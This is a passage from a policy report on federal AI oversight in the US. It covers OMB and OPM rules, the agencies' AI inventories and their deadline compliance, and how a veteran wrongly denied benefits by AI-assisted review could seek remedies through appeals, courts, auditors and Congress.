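Other protections are optional. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors monitor their systems and return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse. It only asks them to consider requiring notice of new AI features, such as the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, so it may not cover a consultant who drafts a bid evaluation with a chatbot. The agency might not find out unless the contract requires disclosure.

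Under a later OMB memo, from December 2025, new solicitations for language models must also require truthful and politically neutral answers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that a GSA contract clause, effective October 19, 2026, lets the government run automated tests of a language model and suspend its use at any time.

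### Hiring: when an official's review removes the safeguards

OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes decisions on hiring, promoting and firing federal employees. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that four common uses generally aren't high-impact: drafting job materials, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

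OPM reasons that an official's independent review, not the AI's output, then justifies the decision. It applies this reasoning even to software that scores and ranks candidates, if an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers.

The official has to consider the whole application, not just the AI's summary, and be sure that the source documents would lead to the same result. OPM tells agencies to treat the use as high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without this review, whatever the agency's written procedure requires.

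An agency that follows these conditions may not save much time. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs 10 minutes to read each application, or 50 hours for all of them. Reading only the AI's summaries, at 2 minutes each, would take her 10 hours, but it would make the use high-impact. If she reads every application in full, the agency can skip the seven practices, but she still spends about 50 hours, though the software may help her find the relevant pages faster. An agency that claims both the exemption and a saving of 40 hours is probably wrong about one of them.

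It's also hard to know whether officials review applications independently. Testing and monitoring could show whether they do, but an agency that assumes they do no longer has to follow OMB's requirements for either. OPM calls for sampling to check accuracy, and its model wording commits agencies to reconsider if audits show that review isn't working, but OPM lets agencies decide how much checking to do.

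The memo applies only to hiring, and OPM states that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. But other agencies apply similar reasoning to more serious decisions. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), excluded any use from the high-impact category if its output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, marked such uses as high-impact while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis for a decision. The same software could therefore have different safeguards depending on which agency used it.

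The government's wording adds to the confusion. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several, but M-25-22 describes the same category with "the primary basis", which allows only one. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which she told FedScoop is much easier to determine. Her test would cover many more systems. Some of them would hardly affect the result, and those would need lighter requirements.

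### What the inventories count

At the end of his first term, Trump ordered agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later made the inventories a legal requirement. For 2025, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) separated individual uses from a consolidated list of widely used commercial AI. The table gives the number of individual uses. The 2024 figure in the second row is for AI that agencies marked as affecting rights or safety.

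| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| High-impact uses | – | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |
| Presumed high-impact but excluded | – | – | 110 |

Brookings puts the growth since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. The percentages differ because they start from different counts for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757, which may be an earlier, incomplete count, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 for that year.

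Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase would have been about 51%. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage were still pilots or hadn't been deployed, so the total is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

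The inventories also omit important uses. The Defense Department doesn't have to report, so the inventories leave out the Army's bid evaluations at White Sands. According to Brookings, they also don't account for AI that agencies deployed through DOGE, such as its tools for choosing contracts and grants to cancel. They do include two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, which look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against DEI.

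Agencies excluded about one presumed high-impact use for every four they marked as high-impact. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 entries from 2024 with those from 2025. Of the uses agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and the downgrades included software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label.

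Even when an agency labels a use high-impact, readers may learn little about the safeguards. Brookings reported on April 15, 2026, that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing risks. That figure may not include everything agencies added around the deadline earlier that month.

### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combines their answers with changes to their inventories.

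| Agency | Actions around April 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk information for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired or withdrew four others |
| Labor | Paused or ended any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but hadn't finished an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
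| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use, and hadn't met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| GSA | Ended no uses, and published no risk levels |

When the article appeared, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security hadn't posted updated inventories or responded. Homeland Security had been running limited operations during a partial government shutdown. One of its high-impact tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identities against a database.

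Agencies did stop using some systems, but the numbers they disclosed are small. Removing the high-impact label can be reasonable. The Department of Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant may not be a principal basis for decisions about anyone. But removing the label lifts the requirements without improving the system or turning it off.

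Few agencies reported using waivers. In one that FedScoop describes, the Energy Department let Los Alamos National Laboratory skip the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department didn't classify the tool as high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver. Waivers may be rare because agencies can meet the requirements, or because reclassifying a system is easier than using a waiver, which requires a report to OMB and annual recertification.

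Homeland Security later gave its own chief AI officer broader power. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. One ban prevents employees from relying solely on AI to arrest people or deny them government benefits. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiration date. The waivers must still comply with the law and government-wide policy. But M-25-21 doesn't prohibit AI from deciding alone, so it wouldn't prevent such decisions if the officer waived the department's ban.

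### The case for lighter rules

The administration argues that earlier rules kept useful technology from the public. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) criticizes the previous administration's "risk-averse approach" and promises to end unnecessary restrictions. In a White House announcement (2025), federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed agencies' slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

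Delays can hurt people. One of the White House's examples is VA software that helps doctors find small growths in lung cancer screening. If paperwork held up a good tool for a year, doctors might miss cancers it would have found. The old rules also strained agencies. When agencies requested extra time to comply with the 2024 memo, they most often cited the requirements for independent evaluations, impact assessments and reducing newly discovered risks, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a federal web page. But an agency that can't evaluate a system independently may not know whether it works, so these requests are also evidence that agencies needed more expertise.

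M-25-21 keeps those three tasks in some form, so the administration's case is stronger for the requirements it removed, such as opt-outs, which can be expensive. That case applies less well to notifying people about adverse decisions, since agencies often send a letter anyway and could add a sentence about AI.

### Agencies as their own judges

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describes memos like these as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into working procedures. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants to use an AI system classifies and tests it, reviews the results and accepts the risk. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the system. OMB can ask for evidence, but it is also urging agencies to adopt AI faster.

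Chief AI officers face the same conflict. The White House describes them as "change agents and AI advocates", yet they also oversee the safeguards and decide on waivers. An officer whose main task is to increase the use of AI has a reason to approve a doubtful system. OMB could reduce the conflict by having another agency's experts review the riskiest systems before use.

Agencies also need qualified people for this work, but the IRS has lost most of the team that oversees its AI, and hiring has slowed elsewhere. According to Brookings, federal agencies posted 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to spring 2026. At least a quarter of AI-specific listings since 2016 date from 2024 or later. Many people hired through those recent listings would still have been on probation when the dismissals began, which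 made them easier to fire.

M-25-21 gives the public no way to enforce its requirements. OPM states that its own memo creates no right enforceable in court. If VA classified the software in Reyes's case as high-impact and then skipped the tests, OMB could demand an explanation, but Reyes would have to challenge her denial under another law.

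## Courts, auditors and Congress

Someone who thinks an agency wrongly refused a benefit can usually appeal, first within the agency and then in court. Suppose a busy VA examiner approves the software's proposed denial of Dana Reyes's claim without noticing the wrong year in her doctor's letter.

### From the denial letter to court

VA must tell Reyes in writing what evidence it considered, which facts it accepted in her favor and which requirement she didn't meet. It doesn't have to tell her that software proposed the result. Wei warned in *Creating Transparency in Automated Decision Systems for Administrative Agencies* (2020) that people may not know an automated system played a part in a decision about them, and often have no meaningful recourse.

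Reyes's best clue is the list of evidence. If she sees that VA relied on her doctor's letter, she can reread the letter and find the wrong year. She then has several ways to challenge the denial.

| Route | Who decides | New evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim | A claims examiner | Required | One year, to protect her back payments |
| Higher-level review | A senior examiner | Not allowed | One year |
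| Board of Veterans' Appeals | A judge within VA | Allowed if she chooses that option | One year |
| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | Judges outside VA | Not allowed | 120 days after the board's decision |

A supplemental claim with a corrected letter is probably her quickest route. She can win without learning that software was involved, and if she does win, VA owes her payments back to the date of her original claim. But nobody has to check whether the software made the same mistake with other veterans' letters.

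The later stages don't test the software either. The board considers the evidence afresh, and when Reyes reaches a court, the court reviews the board's decision, not the examiner's earlier decision on the software's proposal.

### Whether the agency's reasons hold up

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that this standard requires an agency to look at the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the decision. The Transportation Department had canceled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Court rejected the cancellation because the department hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

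Congress has barred the ordinary federal courts from hearing most disputes over veterans' benefits, but the veterans' court applies the same test and can also overturn clearly wrong findings of fact. If the board ignored Reyes's eight years of workshop records, the court can send her case back, and she doesn't have to prove that software caused the mistake.

It is harder to challenge a generated sentence stating that VA had weighed the workshop records when nobody had opened them. Courts presume that officials did their jobs properly, and since the 1940s they have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision. To overcome this, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper conduct. The humanities groups had saved ChatGPT prompts, and TRAX eventually got the Army's AI reports. Reyes would need something like a log showing that the examiner approved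 her denial 40 seconds after opening the file. A court can order VA to hand over such a log only if VA kept one.

A vendor may also claim that its software is a trade secret, but a court may still strike down the agency's decision. In 2007, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the trucking regulator hadn't given the public a chance to comment on the methods behind its model of crash risk. That ruling helps people who challenge a regulation more than it helps someone like Reyes, whose claim has no public comment period.

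### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's property without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court had to decide whether George Eldridge should have had a hearing before the government stopped his Social Security disability payments. It weighed three factors:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it.
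3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability decisions rest largely on medical documents, and that he could get a full hearing later and recover any missed payments.

Suppose Reyes argues that VA should compare the dates in doctors' letters with service records before it adopts a proposed denial. Her benefit would be $180 a month, or $2,160 a year. Of every 1,000 proposed denials, 30 are wrong because of a mistaken date, and the comparison would catch 20 of them. Each comparison takes an examiner 15 minutes and costs VA $15. VA would therefore spend $15,000 on 1,000 comparisons to prevent 20 wrong denials. That is $750 for each, about a third of what a veteran loses in one year.

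These invented figures favor Reyes, but her case would still be difficult. She can appeal and recover the missed payments, as Eldridge could. The Court also looks at the risk of error across most cases, not in rare ones, so VA could answer that its software is accurate on average. Reyes would then need error rates for files like hers. VA may not have measured them, and she has no data of her own.

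Reyes would at least have a property right to protect. In *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the veterans' court, held that veterans who meet the legal requirements have a property right to disability benefits even before VA awards them. Somebody had altered a medical record in Philip Cushman's file, and the court ordered a new hearing without the altered version. Reyes's case is weaker than Cushman's because the mistake in her letter was honest and she had a chance to correct it.

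Due process gives more protection when people can't check the result at all. In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered a teacher-rating system from SAS, which also supplied MiDAS's fraud detection program. Houston's schools used the ratings to help decide which teachers to keep, but SAS kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't verify their scores. The judge let their due process claim go forward. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but the school district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district later settled.

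People accused of fraud also need more safeguards than people in most disability cases, because documents alone may not show what a person intended. Even so, Michigan's officials were not held liable for damages in the 2023 *Cahoo* appeal.

### Handing the decision to somebody else

Congress made VA's secretary responsible for deciding benefit claims and lets the secretary delegate decisions to "officers and employees" of the department. Software is neither an officer nor an employee, so if a system denied Reyes's claim with no employee involved, she could argue that nobody with legal authority had decided it. VA could reply that the secretary made the decision in advance by approving the system's rules, much as an agency decides thousands of cases when it adopts a benefits formula. This reply is stronger for a system with fixed rules that an official can read than for a language model, because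 an official who approves a model can't know how it will treat every file.

The leading case on agencies handing decisions to outsiders is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of a phone company's network competitors could use. The appeals court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to give a decision to an outside body. The agency may take advice from outsiders if it makes the final decision itself and doesn't just rubber-stamp their advice.

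The case concerned other regulators, and the courts haven't settled whether purchased software also counts as an outsider. The best argument that it does, as with the ban on contracting out, is that the vendor's engineers shape each decision. To use the rule, Reyes would have to show that the examiner merely approved the system's answer, which is hard to do when logs are missing.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a private company calculated the figures behind a phone fee, and they took effect unless the Federal Communications Commission acted within 14 days. The Supreme Court held that the commission was still in charge, which shows that little review may be enough. An agency could cite the ruling to defend using software whose decisions are subject to review, though approving the figures behind one quarterly fee is very different from checking thousands of claims.

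### Checking a data match before cutting benefits

One federal law directly addresses the mistake that Michigan and Australia made. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Ortiz, 2022), explains that Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. When an agency compares records from different automated systems to check someone's eligibility, it must independently verify the result before it reduces, stops or finally denies a benefit. A House committee wrote in 1990 that nobody should lose a benefit because of a "raw hit", meaning an unverified match.

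The law wouldn't help with Reyes's first denial, which came from a letter in her own file. But suppose she later receives VA's income-tested pension, and a match with tax records shows $26,000 in wages. Before cutting her pension, VA must check the amount, whether she received the money, and when. Checking whether she received it should reveal if the wages belong to another Dana Reyes. Checking when would prevent the averaging error in MiDAS and Robodebt. VA must also give her notice and time to respond, usually 30 days unless the program has its own deadline.

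An agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of its own officials, can waive verification if it has a "high degree of confidence" in the data. Ortiz explains that the waiver covers only identifying details and the amount of benefits another agency pays. VA could use it to accept Social Security's record of Reyes's monthly check without verification, but not a report of her wages.

The larger gaps are in the law's coverage. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents, under the definitions in the *Privacy Act of 1974*. It exempts certain matches for tax administration, law enforcement and fraud work by inspectors general, and it doesn't apply to data from private companies. It also wouldn't cover a language model that finds a contradiction within a single file, because the model hasn't matched two record systems. GAO found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about which matches the law covers,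 partly because the White House budget office's guidance was unclear.

To win damages, Reyes would have to show that VA broke the law intentionally or willfully and that this cost her money. Getting the pension restored through an ordinary appeal would be much easier.

### Stopping a system

Most of these remedies correct only one decision. VA can also grant Reyes's claim while her case is pending and argue that there is nothing left to decide. The software then keeps running, as Robodebt did after Terry Carney ruled against it.

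A class action makes this harder because it covers many people with the same problem. The veterans' court has been able to hear class actions since a 2017 ruling, but in 2022 the Federal Circuit held that a class couldn't include veterans who hadn't yet received a board decision. Many people the software harmed would never receive one. The class would also have to identify a common flaw, such as a system that always trusts the date in a doctor's letter, and the evidence of such a flaw is in VA's data.

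Challengers outside VA can sometimes ask a court to set aside the policy behind the software. They might argue that the software's criteria are a new rule, and that the agency should have taken public comments before adopting them. *Creating Transparency and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems for Administrative Agencies* (Federation of American Scientists, 2020) recommended that the White House require a comment process for such systems. Without that requirement, the agency can answer that the software only applies existing rules.

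In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who aren't part of a lawsuit. It left class actions available and didn't decide whether courts can still set aside an agency's policy for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Damages are a weak deterrent at the federal level. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue officials for damages after the government wrongly stopped their disability benefits, even though they had suffered hardship before getting the benefits back. Michigan's claimants could instead seek damages under their state's constitution.

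### Auditors and inspectors general

Auditors can examine thousands of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. GAO can demand records from an agency, and its head can sue if the agency refuses, though the White House can block some of these lawsuits. GAO can't order an agency to change or switch off a system, but filing a bid protest with GAO usually suspends the contract while it considers the case.

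GAO's findings can still lead Congress to act. For years, the Small Business Administration (SBA) failed to publish the required list of its AI uses. It posted its first list in March 2026, two months late. After a GAO report on those failures, a House committee unanimously approved a bill requiring yearly reports, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA*.

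Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. They have access to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors, which could help them obtain information that a vendor claims is secret. They can't reverse an agency's denial of a claim or make the agency accept their recommendations.

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Eight sued, including VA's inspector general, Michael Missal. After similar dismissals in Trump's first term, Law&Crime reported, Congress had required 30 days' notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons", but Trump gave neither the notice nor the reasons.

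In September 2025, a federal judge in Washington found that the dismissals violated the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work wasn't irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Trump could also have dismissed them again after giving proper notice. The judge paused the case until the Supreme Court decided another dispute about the president's power to dismiss officials. In July 2026, she told both sides to prepare for motions on the remaining claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. As of late July, she hadn't ruled on the inspectors general's request for back pay.

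The VA inspector general's office has continued to publish critical work under new leadership, including its 2026 review of automated survivors' claims. But the successors of dismissed inspectors general have a reason to be cautious, because a president can dismiss inspectors general without following the law and face no order to reinstate them.

### Records requests, unions and whistleblowers

Reyes can request her own file from VA, and anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Agencies generally have 20 working days to respond, and a requester can sue an agency that doesn't. But FOIA covers only existing records, so requesters can't use it to make VA explain a model's answer or create a missing log. Agencies can also withhold trade secrets and many internal discussions.

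Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes dozens of requests to more than 15 agencies for prompts, test results, source code and other records. The group was still waiting for a meaningful response to most of these requests. It learned that VA had used AI to help repeal guidance documents, and it obtained a February 2025 GSA guide urging agencies to use AI to sort documents according to the administration's priorities. HUD released an email about spreadsheets that marked parts of regulations for elimination. Democracy Forward inferred that AI had helped produce the spreadsheets, partly because they turned up in a search for AI records.

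Federal unions can often demand the information they need to bargain. They can also negotiate over how new software affects employees, for example through quotas or training. But agencies don't have to bargain over how many staff they have, and can choose whether to bargain over technology. In March 2025, Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many agencies, including VA, which ended most of its union contracts that August. Unions challenged the order in court.

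Local 777, whose members work at sites such as locks, dams and flood-control reservoirs, has told Congress that it wants agencies to disclose when they use AI in decisions about their missions or workforce, and to document the effect on staff.

An examiner who sees software denying valid claims can report it to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects whistleblowers. The law protects reports of illegal conduct, gross mismanagement and serious dangers to the public, but it may not protect an examiner who simply thinks the software is a bad idea. The special counsel can require an agency's head to investigate the agency and report back.

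Trump dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a judge ruled the removal illegal and emphasized the special counsel's need for independence from the president. An appeals court allowed the removal a few days later while the case continued, and Dellinger dropped his lawsuit.

### Bills in Congress

Congress can change the law, subpoena officials and refuse to fund a system, as some members have tried to do with Medicare's pilot. Most of the bills on AI and jobs would only collect information. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. The table covers the proposals most relevant to staff cuts and automated decisions.

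| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs | In Senate committee; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act | Require yearly reports on the SBA's use of AI | Passed by the House in 2026 |
| Eliminating BIAS Act | Require civil rights offices at agencies that use, fund or oversee AI | Reintroduced in early 2026 |
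| No Robot Bosses Act | Ban employment decisions that rely exclusively on software | Introduced in the House in 2025 |
| Transparent Automated Governance Act | Require notice of automated decisions and a human appeal | Expired with the previous Congress |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in November. The bill would require agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off "substantially due" to AI, how many they had hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many vacant posts they had decided not to fill because of it. The department would publish the results. In September 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 3108 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill-tracking page, still listed the Senate version as in committee. The House version (2026) dates from June 18.

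The question about vacant posts is the most useful one for federal agencies, because VA and others have mostly shrunk by not replacing people. But the bill counts only vacant posts that somebody held during the previous quarter. Suppose an examiner retires in January and VA leaves her post empty because of the hiring limit. If VA decides in September that software has made the post unnecessary, it would have nothing to report. An agency could also attribute a cut to its budget instead of AI, since the bill doesn't define "substantially due" or set a penalty for leaving cuts out.

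Other lawmakers want broader statistics. In March 2026, ten senators from both parties asked the Labor Department to collect and publish data on AI's effect on jobs, FedScoop reported. A House committee has approved a bill requiring the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect data on workplace AI, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee's *@EdWorkforceCmte Passes 11 Bills on Antisemitism, Student Freedoms, Workforce Policy*. Experts expect AI to change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). If they are right, a count of layoffs would miss much of the change. On October 23, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The bill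 could help examiners who lose their jobs, but not the veterans whose claims they handled.

The SBA bill would require the agency to tell Congress whether each AI use needs human involvement and whether the tool meets a real need, according to FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA’s hand on AI reporting*. The bill applies only to the SBA, but Congress could ask VA or the IRS for the same information.

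The Eliminating BIAS Act, from Democrats Ed Markey and Summer Lee, would put experts on algorithmic discrimination in agencies and have them report to Congress. An earlier version from 2023 never got past committee, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies to combat discrimination*. The No Robot Bosses Act, as described by Rep. Bonamici's office (2025), would protect job applicants and employees, but not people who apply for benefits.

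The Transparent Automated Governance Act, a bill that expired before becoming law, would have helped Reyes most. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-89*, it would have directed the White House budget office to make agencies notify people when using certain automated systems in critical decisions. Someone who believed the system had made a mistake could then have asked for a person to review the decision. AGORA's *TAG Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that GAO would have reviewed whether agencies complied. As a law, it would have outlasted the similar notice requirements that the budget office dropped in 2025.

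Pending bills that don't become law by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will expire too.
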